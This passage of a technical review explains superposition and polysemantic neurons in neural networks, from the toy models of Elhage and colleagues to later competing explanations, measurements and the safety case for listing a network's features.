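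In the trained networks, dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a particular shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Features that would fit in 30 dimensions | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 40 | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 45 | No |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 60 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 75 | Yes |
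| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 80 | Yes |

A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one rotated by 45 degrees. The last column may explain why antipodal pairs are so common. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, and antipodal pairs reach that limit. A network that represents more than 2m features must therefore have some positive interference, which the ReLU alone does not remove.

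For uniform superposition, where all features are equally important and equally sparse, Elhage and colleagues compared the network's task to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another will spread out over a sphere. Some solutions to that problem split into smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one shape cannot interfere with those in another. The triangular bipyramid, the solution for five points in three dimensions, splits into a triangle and an antipodal pair. In the networks, three features therefore had a dimensionality of 2/3 and two had 1/2, whereas an equal division would have given each 3/5.

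The fractions in each shape also add up to its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues first reported this as an empirical pattern. In another comment, Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, related it to leverage scores, a measure from linear algebra that always adds up to the number of independent directions. Shi and colleagues give the general rule that the dimensionalities never add up to more than the rank of W, which is at most m. Superposition therefore divides a fixed number of dimensions into smaller shares. For example, a 30-dimensional network of antipodal pairs represents only 60 of 400 available features.

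Real features are unlikely to be equally important or independent, so Elhage and colleagues also varied these conditions. When they made one of five features arranged in a pentagon rarer, the pentagon first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two antipodal pairs. Features that always appear together tended to be perpendicular, while features that never appear together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference is negative. If there was no room for two features that always appear together, the network often stored one blend of both.

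In one of these experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 10 dimensions on two groups of ten features, where all the features in a group appear together. The network represented each group's features in nearly perpendicular directions. A researcher who showed this network inputs from only one group would see ten features in ten dimensions and no sign of superposition, though the network holds 20 features.

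They also followed some networks through training and saw features jump from one dimensionality to another at the same moments that the loss suddenly dropped. Separately, they calculated the most damaging small change to each network's input, limited to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition increased, the harm from these changes more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. This happened because every overlap lets a change in one feature disturb another. Real networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that superposition explains this vulnerability, because there are good explanations that do not involve it.

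### The compressed sensing bound

Elhage and colleagues also bounded what any network of this kind could do, using the compressed sensing result mentioned earlier for word vectors. Suppose a network reproduces every input with at most k active features to within a small error. Its k largest outputs then identify the active features, whose exact strengths are easy to solve for. The network and these two steps together solve the compressed sensing problem, so m must be at least of the order of k log(n/k).

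In the toy data, the number of active features is not fixed. Each of the n features is active with probability p, so k is about pn, and the bound becomes

m ≥ C · n · p · log(1/p)

where C is a constant. The number of features per dimension can therefore be at most of the order of 1/(p log(1/p)). Ignoring the constant, that is about 4 when a feature is active on one input in ten, 22 at one in a hundred, and 145 at one in a thousand.

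At a given sparsity, then, the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially, as described in the first section, but exponentially many features fit only if the number active at once stays fixed. If each feature has its own fixed chance of appearing, adding features also increases the number active together. In the trained networks, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, which is consistent with the bound.

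Elhage and colleagues thought this was good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition, although the bound allows the number of features per dimension to grow without limit as features become rarer. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the trained networks, because it assumes W roughly preserves the lengths of all sparse inputs, and W doesn't do this when a network drops features.

The toy network has only one linear step and a ReLU, so it is also a weaker decoder than compressed sensing algorithms, which can search for the sparsest explanation of the activations. Shi and colleagues show that a single linear map that reads back every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k, while sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 active features out of 100,000, and ignoring constants, the linear map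 needs about 10,000 dimensions and sparse optimisation about 700. A layer can therefore contain features that a simple readout cannot extract.

### Computing with shared neurons

The toy networks described so far only stored features and read them back. Their compressed layer had no activation function, so it had no privileged basis and therefore no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the same model. With 10 features and 5 neurons, every neuron represented one feature when features were active on at least half of the inputs, and every neuron was polysemantic when they were active on 8 per cent or fewer. In between, the network contained both kinds. But the ReLU didn't help with the task, and the network bypassed it where possible, for example by using positive biases to keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU leaves its input unchanged.

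They therefore gave the network a task that needs the ReLU. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with 3 features and 6 neurons learned this solution. Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 100 features of decreasing importance and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if none shared a neuron.

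| Share of inputs on which a feature is active | What the 40 neurons look like |
|---|---|
| 100 or 30 per cent | Each neuron serves one feature |
| 10 per cent | A few neurons are slightly polysemantic |
| 3 per cent | A few neurons are highly polysemantic and serve unimportant features |
| 1 or 0.3 per cent | More neurons are polysemantic, each serving more features |
| 0.1 per cent | All neurons are highly polysemantic |

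The networks were computing on more features than they could have handled with dedicated neurons, though only approximately. Elhage and colleagues could not say how much the networks gained from this, because changing the sparsity changes the task, and losses on different tasks cannot be compared.

Many neurons at intermediate sparsity had one large weight, for a primary feature, and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, and the other features show up only among weaker activations. The toy network shows that superposition can produce this pattern, which had undermined the ratings of SoLU neurons.

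Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one of the networks handled interference. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and its output weights are 0.5 for the first feature and 2 for the second. If x₁ is zero and x₂ is −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. The second output is correct at 1, and the first receives a false signal of only 0.25. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is zero, the neuron's value is 2. The first output is correct, but the second receives a false signal of 4. Another neuron cancels that signal by pushing the second output strongly down whenever x₁ is positive, so the output's ReLU returns zero. The unequal weights concentrate the interference on one feature, where a single inhibiting neuron can remove it.

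*Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that when the hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is hard to tell computation in superposition from compressed computation, a related phenomenon in which a network performs more computations than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues themselves asked whether the absolute value is typical of what networks compute or an unusually convenient case. It involves one feature at a time, and most useful computations combine several.

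In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit studied tasks that combine features, such as checking, for many pairs of on-off features, whether both are present. They proved that, for a broad class of such tasks, computing m′ output features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. They also constructed networks for the pairwise task that nearly reach these limits. Representing m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons, so computing these outputs takes exponentially more neurons than representing them.

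For a million features, leaving out constants, the formulas give about 14 neurons for storage, and about 3,700 neurons and 14 million parameters for computation. The storage figure again assumes that few features are active at once. Computing in superposition still takes far fewer neurons than features, but the saving is limited because the number of features a layer can compute grows roughly with the square of its width. The number of parameters is a good guide to how many features the layer can compute. Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound applies to a network design that must be able to perform every task in a family, so a particular task may need less.

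If these results carry over to language models, the residual stream, which mainly carries features between layers, could hold many more features than an MLP layer of similar width could compute. But Adler and Shavit proved what networks can and cannot do in principle, and did not show that training finds constructions like theirs.

### What was new

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that superposition was not a new idea. In the first version of the paper, they credited it to the Circuits project and to a 2019 proposal by Cheung and colleagues for storing several complete networks in one set of weights. In a revised version, they also credited Arora and colleagues and thanked two researchers for pointing out work missing from the first version.

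"Toy Models of Superposition" was the first paper, as far as Elhage and colleagues knew, to show unambiguously that a neural network had features in superposition, and this was its main novelty. They had chosen the features themselves, so, unlike with BERT or InceptionV1, anyone could read the features' directions from the weights and see that the network put them in superposition only when this lowered the loss.

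The paper's theory of when superposition occurs was also new. Earlier writers had noted that sharing neurons works best when features rarely appear together. The toy models turned this into a calculation from sparsity and importance, which also predicts that a layer can contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Nobody had predicted the geometric shapes that the features formed.

### Replications and real networks

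Several researchers outside the project replicated parts of it before publication, writing their own code from an early draft. Besides McGrath, they included Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI, and Spencer Becker-Kahn at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in Tübingen, replicated the basic results and the experiments with a ReLU in the hidden layer. All of them reproduced the main results they tested. Sachan added that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions, so the thresholds calculated above are specific to the ReLU.

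The replications make it very unlikely that a coding error produced the results, but they do not show whether real networks behave the same way. The argument that they do rests on four observations that Elhage and colleagues thought their models explained. Polysemantic neurons exist, and they often share a layer with monosemantic ones. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, which detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic, as one would expect if that layer has to tell apart many rare cases, such as the word "die" in different languages.

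All four observations were known before the toy models existed, so none of them was a risky prediction. The last two also depend on how rare the features are, which nobody had measured. Later researchers built other toy models that can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

"Toy Models of Superposition" assumes that features correspond to directions, and this assumption did face a test it could have failed. Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's co-authors, and colleagues had trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could recover the state of the board from its activations with a small nonlinear network but not with a linear readout, which seemed to contradict the assumption. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features, and Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, showed that it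 was. The model represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. A linear readout could recover this, and changing the activations along the directions it found made the model predict moves that were legal on the altered board. The result supports the assumption, but it does not show whether there are more features than dimensions.

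Elhage and colleagues expected some of their findings to carry over to real networks, especially superposition itself and the division into monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the link with adversarial examples. They were much less sure of the jumps during training and the geometry, and thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly specific to their model. They wanted to settle this because listing all of a network's features could help to rule out harmful behaviour, and they sketched three ways to make such a list despite superposition. But they did not know how many features a real network represents, how sparse those features are, or whether larger networks would need superposition less. Their first open question was whether any statistical test could detect superposition.

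## Competing explanations of polysemantic neurons, 2022 to 2026

Elhage and colleagues could see superposition in their toy models because they had chosen the features themselves. In a real network, researchers see only polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, and superposition is one of several possible reasons for this. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer's features lie along directions and outnumber its dimensions, and observing a polysemantic neuron doesn't establish either claim. If researchers use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, every polysemantic neuron seems to confirm the hypothesis, and they can easily miss evidence for other causes.

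Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for polysemantic neurons, and several of them could be true of the same layer. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, rotating a layer's axes helps only if the layer has no more features than neurons, the easier case that much of the research on disentangled representations assumes.

### Too few dimensions

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treated a layer's dimensions as a scarce resource that training divides among features. They called each feature's share its capacity, which is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues called dimensionality. Capacity runs from 0 for a feature that the network drops to 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself.

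When the loss is at its lowest, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce it. All the features that share dimensions must then have the same marginal benefit, which is the fall in loss from a little more capacity. A feature keeps a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this level when it has one. The network drops a feature if its marginal benefit is below this level even when it has no capacity. Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that each extra bit of capacity helps less than the last. With increasing returns, moving capacity from one feature to another can always reduce the loss further, until every feature has a whole dimension or none.

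To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to add up the squares of all the features, each multiplied by its importance, using fewer neurons than there are features. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ on two features computes

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The first two terms are useful. The third is an error that is zero unless both features are present, so sharing a neuron adds little error on average if the two rarely occur together.

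How much features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. Kurtosis is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. In this network, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. If a feature is present with probability p and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so it must be present on fewer than 60 per cent of inputs to share dimensions. The table applies the formulas to three neurons and six features, five with an importance of 1 and a sixth whose importance varies.

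| Share of inputs on which each feature is present | Kurtosis | The network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below | The sixth feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 10 per cent | 18 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 1 per cent | 180 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

Between the two limits, the sixth feature shares dimensions with the others, and the limits move further apart as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues had found the same three outcomes in networks with ReLUs, though with different boundaries. The activation function also affects which features interfere with one another. The squaring network keeps all the features in one large block, whereas they often formed small separate groups in networks with ReLUs. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with several other activation functions,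 and found that their theory predicted the behaviour of a broad family of two-layer networks.

If a shortage of dimensions causes polysemanticity, polysemantic neurons should mostly represent rare or unimportant features, and they should disappear once a layer has a neuron for every feature. But the theory describes the arrangement with the lowest loss, and Shi and colleagues point out that training may not reach it. The squaring network is also a poor guide to individual neurons because its output, apart from a constant, is the squared length of the activation vector, which stays the same if all the axes rotate. So nothing would keep a feature on a single neuron, even if the network had more neurons than features. Scherlis and colleagues recognised rotated features as a separate cause of polysemanticity and left them out of their study.

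### Chance collisions

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity* that a layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism step by step. Their network resembles the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the size of its activations. Each input contains only one feature.

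The weights start at random, so each feature has a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the rest. Training then magnifies the difference. The reconstruction error pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount. Suppose the upward push is 5 per cent of a weight's size and the downward push is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 gains 0.015 and loses 0.01, so it grows, whereas a weight of 0.1 gains 0.005 and loses 0.01, so it shrinks. As the network gets better at reproducing the feature, the upward push weakens, and more weights shrink to zero until only the largest is left.

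Two features may start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false signal for the other, and training pushes one or both off the neuron. If the signs differ, as when dogs raise the neuron's activation and aeroplanes lower it, the false signals are negative and the ReLU at the output removes them. The loss then doesn't push the two features apart, so the neuron remains polysemantic.

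With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair collides with probability 1/m. About half of the collisions involve opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly n²/4m.

| Features | Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
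| 10,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 25 |

In networks trained with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. If a shortage of dimensions were the only cause, 10,000 neurons would be enough to separate 10,000 features, but if chance is the cause, it takes about 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one. The chance explanation also implies that a network retrained from different random weights will combine different features.

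A different toy model also suggests that a network's starting point matters. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) compared networks trained with a penalty on their activations to one that had no penalty but started with negative biases, which keep a neuron off unless its input is strong. The second network's neurons were about as monosemantic as those of the best penalised network, and its loss was lower, so some polysemanticity in these models was avoidable without hurting performance. In that study, weaker penalties left more polysemantic neurons, whereas in the model of Lecomte and colleagues the penalty helps to make collisions permanent. Both results are possible because a penalty concentrates each feature on fewer neurons, which removes mixtures caused by features spreading across neurons but can't prevent two features from concentrating on the same one.

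The collision result depends heavily on showing the network one feature at a time. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and sometimes together. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The formula from the two-feature toy model partly supports this view. If two features of equal importance are each present on 1 per cent of inputs, sharing a dimension raises the loss by only about 0.00003, so the pressure to separate them is weak but not zero.

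It is less clear how often such collisions happen in MLP layers. In the toy network, a neuron represents one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. A ReLU neuron cannot have negative activations, so a later layer would need another way to tell the features apart, such as the activity of other neurons.

### The right features on the wrong axes

Neurons also look polysemantic if a layer's features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, as in the first section's example of snouts and wheels. This is expected by default in a layer without a privileged basis, but if a layer applies a ReLU to each neuron, there must be some reason why its features don't align with individual neurons.

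*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists noise during training among the proposed causes of polysemanticity. A common form of noise is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Suppose it switches off each neuron with a probability of 10 per cent and scales up the others to compensate. If a feature of strength 1 sits on one neuron, its signal has a variance of 0.11. Spreading the feature equally over eight neurons reduces the variance to 0.014, because the network rarely loses many of them at once. Eight features can be spread over the same eight neurons in perpendicular directions. Each neuron then carries all eight features, although there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

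Shi and colleagues note that standard methods such as principal component analysis return no more directions than there are dimensions. If rotation alone explained polysemantic neurons, researchers would not need more directions than that.

Neurons may be polysemantic because features don't line up with individual neurons. The evidence for this is good for vectors without a privileged basis, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT's vectors were as meaningful as the coordinates. It is weaker for layers with activation functions, where Bau and colleagues showed with a rotation experiment that neurons aren't arbitrary axes. Training may still have rotated some features partly away from the neurons in these layers. That would be enough to make neurons polysemantic, but it would not explain how a layer could represent more concepts than it has neurons.

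### Meaning that changes with strength

The explanations so far depend on a feature keeping the same meaning at any strength. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) questioned this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Suppose a layer represents something with strength s along one direction, and the next layer has two neurons, A = ReLU(s) and B = ReLU(s − 1). One output is A − 2B and another is B. If s is 0.5, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. If s is 2, they are 0 and 1. The direction has one meaning when weak and another when strong, so it would look polysemantic even if no other feature overlapped with it.

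Each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary between the inputs that switch it on and those that leave it off. Two neurons in the first layer can divide the space into four regions, and all the neurons of a deep network divide it into a very large number of regions, called polytopes. Within a polytope, each neuron stays either on or off, so the network computes a linear function plus a constant. Black and colleagues gave each polytope a code with one bit per neuron, 1 for on and 0 for off. They proposed that a polysemantic direction passes through several groups of polytopes, each group with its own meaning.

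*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argued that the direction of an activation vector does not fully determine what it represents. In its experiment, all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 for a photograph were multiplied by the same number, and the later layers were run on the result. This kept the direction of the activation vector the same, but scaling up the activations for a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. The answer would have stayed the same in a fully linear network, or in a ReLU network without biases, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. The change therefore comes from the biases, which set the thresholds at which neurons switch on.

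Black and colleagues wanted to keep directions in some form. They noted that when a change in a direction's strength changed the network's answer, the new answer was often related to the old one, as with cheetahs and cougars. They suggested that a direction keeps its meaning only within a limited range of strengths. They also reported that groups of polytopes could identify regions with a single meaning in image and language models, and that boundaries between polytopes were denser where the meaning changed.

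It isn't clear how well the scaling experiment reflects a network's ordinary behaviour, because it scaled every feature at once, possibly to strengths that no photograph produces. Many language models also normalise a vector before each layer, which removes much of the effect of scaling it. Another problem is that the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and anyone who divides a space finely enough will find that each piece has only one meaning. Black and colleagues accepted that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions and would have to predict more to be worth using.

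Single neurons may show something similar. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence from *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that different concepts tend to occupy mostly separate ranges of a neuron's activation. This doesn't distinguish a nonlinear code from superposition, because Elhage and colleagues had found neurons in toy models with one strong feature and several weaker ones, and such a neuron would also respond to different features at different strengths.

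Some features may not lie along a single direction. Engels and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, found that language models represent days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional space. Replacing the activations in that space changed the models' answers to simple questions. If Monday's direction lined up with one neuron, the neuron would also respond to Monday's neighbours on the circle, Sunday and Tuesday, at 62 per cent of the strength, even though it measures a single position in the week. The interpretation is disputed, because a circle can also appear when a layer compresses ordinary one-dimensional features that tend to occur together.

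### Concepts that people do not recognise

A neuron that seems polysemantic may have a single meaning that the observer fails to see. For example, if a neuron responded to dolphins, bullet trains and aeroplane wings, someone who knew nothing about drag might call it polysemantic, but an engineer would see that all three are streamlined.

Pichat and colleagues proposed a more specific version for language models. They argue that a neuron combines the categories represented by neurons in the previous layer, and that the most useful part of its activation range is where those categories overlap. For example, a neuron that adds a signal for animals to a signal for water might respond at strength 1 to a dog or a swimming pool, and at strength 2 to a fish. This mixture lets later layers detect aquatic animals with a simple threshold, much as mixed selectivity can make combinations easier to read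 out in the brain.

A neuron's weaker responses may help distinguish a useful mixture from superposition. In a useful mixture, the neuron responds weakly to parts of the theme it responds to most strongly, such as animals and water. In superposition, unrelated features share the neuron, so there is no reason to expect its weaker responses to relate to its strongest one.

Some neurons may seem polysemantic only because researchers have overlooked the one thing they represent. The best measurements of this concern neurons that represent a word itself, whichever of its meanings applies. Ait Hou and Hwa compared neuron activations for 407 ambiguous words, using a collection of text in which people had marked each word's meaning. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the average similarity of activations was 0.117 when two sentences shared a word but not a meaning, and 0.076 when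 they shared a meaning but not a word. In the smaller models, too, similarity was higher for a shared word than for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the word form had less influence in later layers, as one would expect if the model gradually works out which meaning applies.

Ait Hou and Hwa then adjusted a standard measure of polysemanticity to allow for neurons that detect word forms. After the adjustment, 6.5 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons that the measure had marked as polysemantic in one middle layer no longer counted, and the average over all layers was 10.4 per cent. They called this a conservative lower bound, because for each word they corrected only the 50 neurons that detected it best. The estimate is specific to text chosen for its ambiguous words, but it is one of the few attempts to measure how much apparent polysemanticity has another cause.

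As with the Aniston neuron, it is hard to rule out a single hidden meaning. But at least one mixture in Mu and Andreas's network, of clean rooms and igloos, caused mistakes and doesn't look like a useful concept.

### Evidence from trained networks

Several studies have looked for superposition in networks trained on real data. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes, classifiers that try to detect a named property using only a few of a layer's neurons. The property may have a dedicated neuron if one is enough to detect it, and is spread out if the classifier needs several. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports that they found many features in superposition in early layers and dedicated neurons for high-level features in the middle layers.

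That pattern fits what Elhage and colleagues had expected of early layers. But a probe that needs several neurons to detect a feature shows only that the feature is spread across them. Features perpendicular to one another would also be spread out if their directions didn't line up with individual neurons. Probes also test only for properties researchers have chosen, so they can't count all the features in a layer.

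Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction about how a network's loss falls as its width grows. As Shi and colleagues describe the argument, the squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so if a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, the loss from interference should also fall as 1/m. Doubling the width should then halve the loss. The prediction held in Liu and colleagues' toy model, except when some features were far more common than others. In publicly available language models, they found that the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 (± 0.04), so doubling the width leaves 53 per cent of the loss.

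The match is impressive but comes from only one part of the models, the final step that turns a vector into a prediction for each possible token. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of at most 1,600 numbers, so its token directions must overlap. The study supports the idea that interference at this step affects the loss. It provides little evidence about neurons in MLP layers, because this step has no such neurons and its features are known in advance.

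Other researchers investigated the link between superposition and adversarial examples that had appeared in the toy models. Shi and colleagues report that Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the overlaps between a network's class directions to derive the most damaging small change to an input. In small networks trained on artificial data, real attacks changed the input in almost exactly the derived direction. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image networks trained on photographs, attacks matched the overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output. These results show that overlap can make a network vulnerable, but not that it is the usual cause of vulnerability.

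Attempts to count features in ordinary networks have given conflicting results. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found signs of less superposition in more robust image networks. Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features differently and found that it could rise as networks became more robust. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to these indirect measures, which may change for reasons unrelated to the number of features.

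### Measuring polysemantic neurons

Measures of polysemanticity have also improved, though none identifies its cause. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) scored units in ResNet-50, an image network. They took the 50 image patches that activated each unit most and turned them into vectors using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They divided the vectors into two to five groups, then scored how well the groups were separated, how well they matched the photographs' labels, and how easily each group could be named. The index is the product of these three scores.

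Units in the network's last block had higher scores than those in the block before. Pasting a patch that matched one of a unit's groups into an image also raised the unit's activation more than pasting in other patches did. The higher scores in the last block fit superposition, because later layers detect rarer things, but they could also arise because later units are more closely tied to particular classes. A unit that detects dog heads could score highly if different breeds formed separate groups, even though it has one meaning.

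The index also has a flaw. To estimate how well separated the groups would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar randomly rotated the patch vectors and grouped them again. Rotation preserves the distances between the vectors, so the rotated copies contain the same groups as the original. The comparison therefore can't show whether the groups are real, and the index depends on its other two scores.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* used a simpler measure. For each class in a dataset, it listed the 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations, then counted how many neurons the lists shared. On IMDB film reviews, the lists for favourable and unfavourable reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent, only about double the 30 per cent expected by chance. The two kinds of review also share most of their vocabulary, and some neurons may be strongly active on almost any text, so the overlap doesn't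 show that the neurons have unrelated meanings.

An experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), described by Shi and colleagues, came closer to testing a cause. They split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of connections the same. On small logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate, especially where neurons had been serving many features. The gain in accuracy would be expected if the networks had too few neurons for their features, but not if the features shared neurons through harmless collisions, because separating features that never interfere should leave accuracy unchanged. But random splits did almost as well as chosen ones, and the experiment changed the pattern of connections as well as the number of neurons, so some of the gain may have come from the new pattern.

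In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues concluded that nobody had measured how much each proposed cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The toy models show that limited capacity and chance can each produce polysemantic neurons, but not which cause is more common in GPT-2 or InceptionV1. Shi and colleagues added that labelling neurons cannot show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, which would require counting the features that researchers can recover accurately.

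### How to separate the explanations

The explanations imply different results, so researchers could test them against each other by training the same kind of network on the same data at several widths, and several times at each width from different random weights. Judges who did not know which network a neuron came from would then rate its responses at all levels of activation, not only the strongest.

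| Explanation | When the layer becomes wider | When training restarts from other random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | Polysemantic neurons disappear once every feature has a neuron, and the loss falls along the way | The commonest and most important features keep their own neurons |
| Chance collisions | Their number falls in proportion to 1/width, with little effect on the loss | Different features share neurons |
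| Rotated axes | They remain, but one rotation makes the whole layer readable | The rotation changes |
| Meaning that changes with strength | They may remain, and no rotation helps | No clear prediction |
| Unrecognised concepts | They remain | The same triggers share a neuron again |

The preliminary report by Lecomte and colleagues suggests a further experiment. Researchers could duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output doesn't change, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training. If the neuron was polysemantic by chance, each copy might take over one of its features with little change in the loss. If the layer was short of neurons, the extra neuron should reduce the loss, and the network might use it for a feature it had represented badly or not at all. In the terms of Scherlis and colleagues, this measures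 the marginal benefit of capacity. If the benefit is close to zero, the layer has no shortage. Lecomte and colleagues called for research on this trade-off between performance and polysemanticity.

A serious problem with widening a layer to test for a shortage of neurons is that a wider network may not represent the same features as a narrow one. The theory of limited capacity predicts that a network drops its least important features first, so a wider network would represent some of the features that a narrower one dropped. The SoLU models, in which some neurons seemed to split as the models grew, may have shown another version of this. If the number of features grows with the number of neurons, polysemantic neurons will remain at every width, even if a shortage of neurons is their only cause. The experiment could then rule out a shortage only with an estimate of how many features the network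 represents at each width, which a list of its neurons cannot provide.

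## From reading neurons to searching for a different basis, 2022 to 2024

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a network's features for safety reasons. They hoped that people could one day say with confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive or manipulate its users. Listing every feature was the best way they could see to support such a claim, and superposition prevented it. Their argument extended the problem from reading circuits, where polysemantic neurons had been an obstacle in 2020, to making any general claim about a model.

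### The argument for listing every feature

The claim that a model never deceives covers all inputs. Nobody can test them all, so the claim has to rest on understanding the network's parts, as in Olah's comparison with computer programs. Elhage and colleagues proposed features as the parts. A complete list of features would also include dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They hoped to show, for example, that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. This is narrower than showing that a model has no such feature, which they did not expect to do, since a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too.

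If features are directions, listing the features means listing directions. This is easy without superposition. In a layer whose features line up with its neurons, listing the neurons also lists the features. In a layer without a privileged basis, a researcher can find one interpretable direction, remove it from the activations, and search what remains. When snouts and wheels lie at right angles, as in the first section, removing the snout direction doesn't change the wheel signal.

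The same procedure fails for the triangle of snouts, wheels and leaves. Removing the snout direction moves wheels to (0, 0.87) and leaves to (0, −0.87), which lie on one line. Removing either one then removes both, so the search ends with two directions although there are three features. After the first removal, a photograph with a wheel and a leaf at equal strength lands on (0, 0), the same point as a blank photograph.

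Conversely, given the full list of feature directions, compressed sensing can usually identify which features are active and "unfold" the layer into a larger one with a neuron for each feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that lists the features a "solution to superposition".

Two steps in this argument are empirical. Word vectors had already provided some evidence for the first, that features are directions. In 2022 the evidence for the second, that real networks represent more features than they have dimensions, was indirect. Superposition makes a search by removal fail for geometric reasons, but other searches can succeed, since Arora and colleagues had already found overlapping atoms in word vectors. The claim that safety requires a list of all features is a judgement about strategy, which no experiment on superposition can confirm. Even with a perfect list, researchers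 would still have to trace what the features do, and Elhage and colleagues called such a list only "a significant step" towards ruling out particular circuits.

The argument also assumes that a network has a definite set of features, so that "all features" has a meaning. A list made from one narrow kind of text wouldn't be enough, because in the toy network with two groups of features, overlap could be invisible within a group. Simpler safety checks have a similar weakness. One could flag a text as deceptive if its activation vector resembles those of known deceptive texts, but when unrelated features overlap, the resemblance may come from a harmless feature.

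### Removing superposition or decoding it

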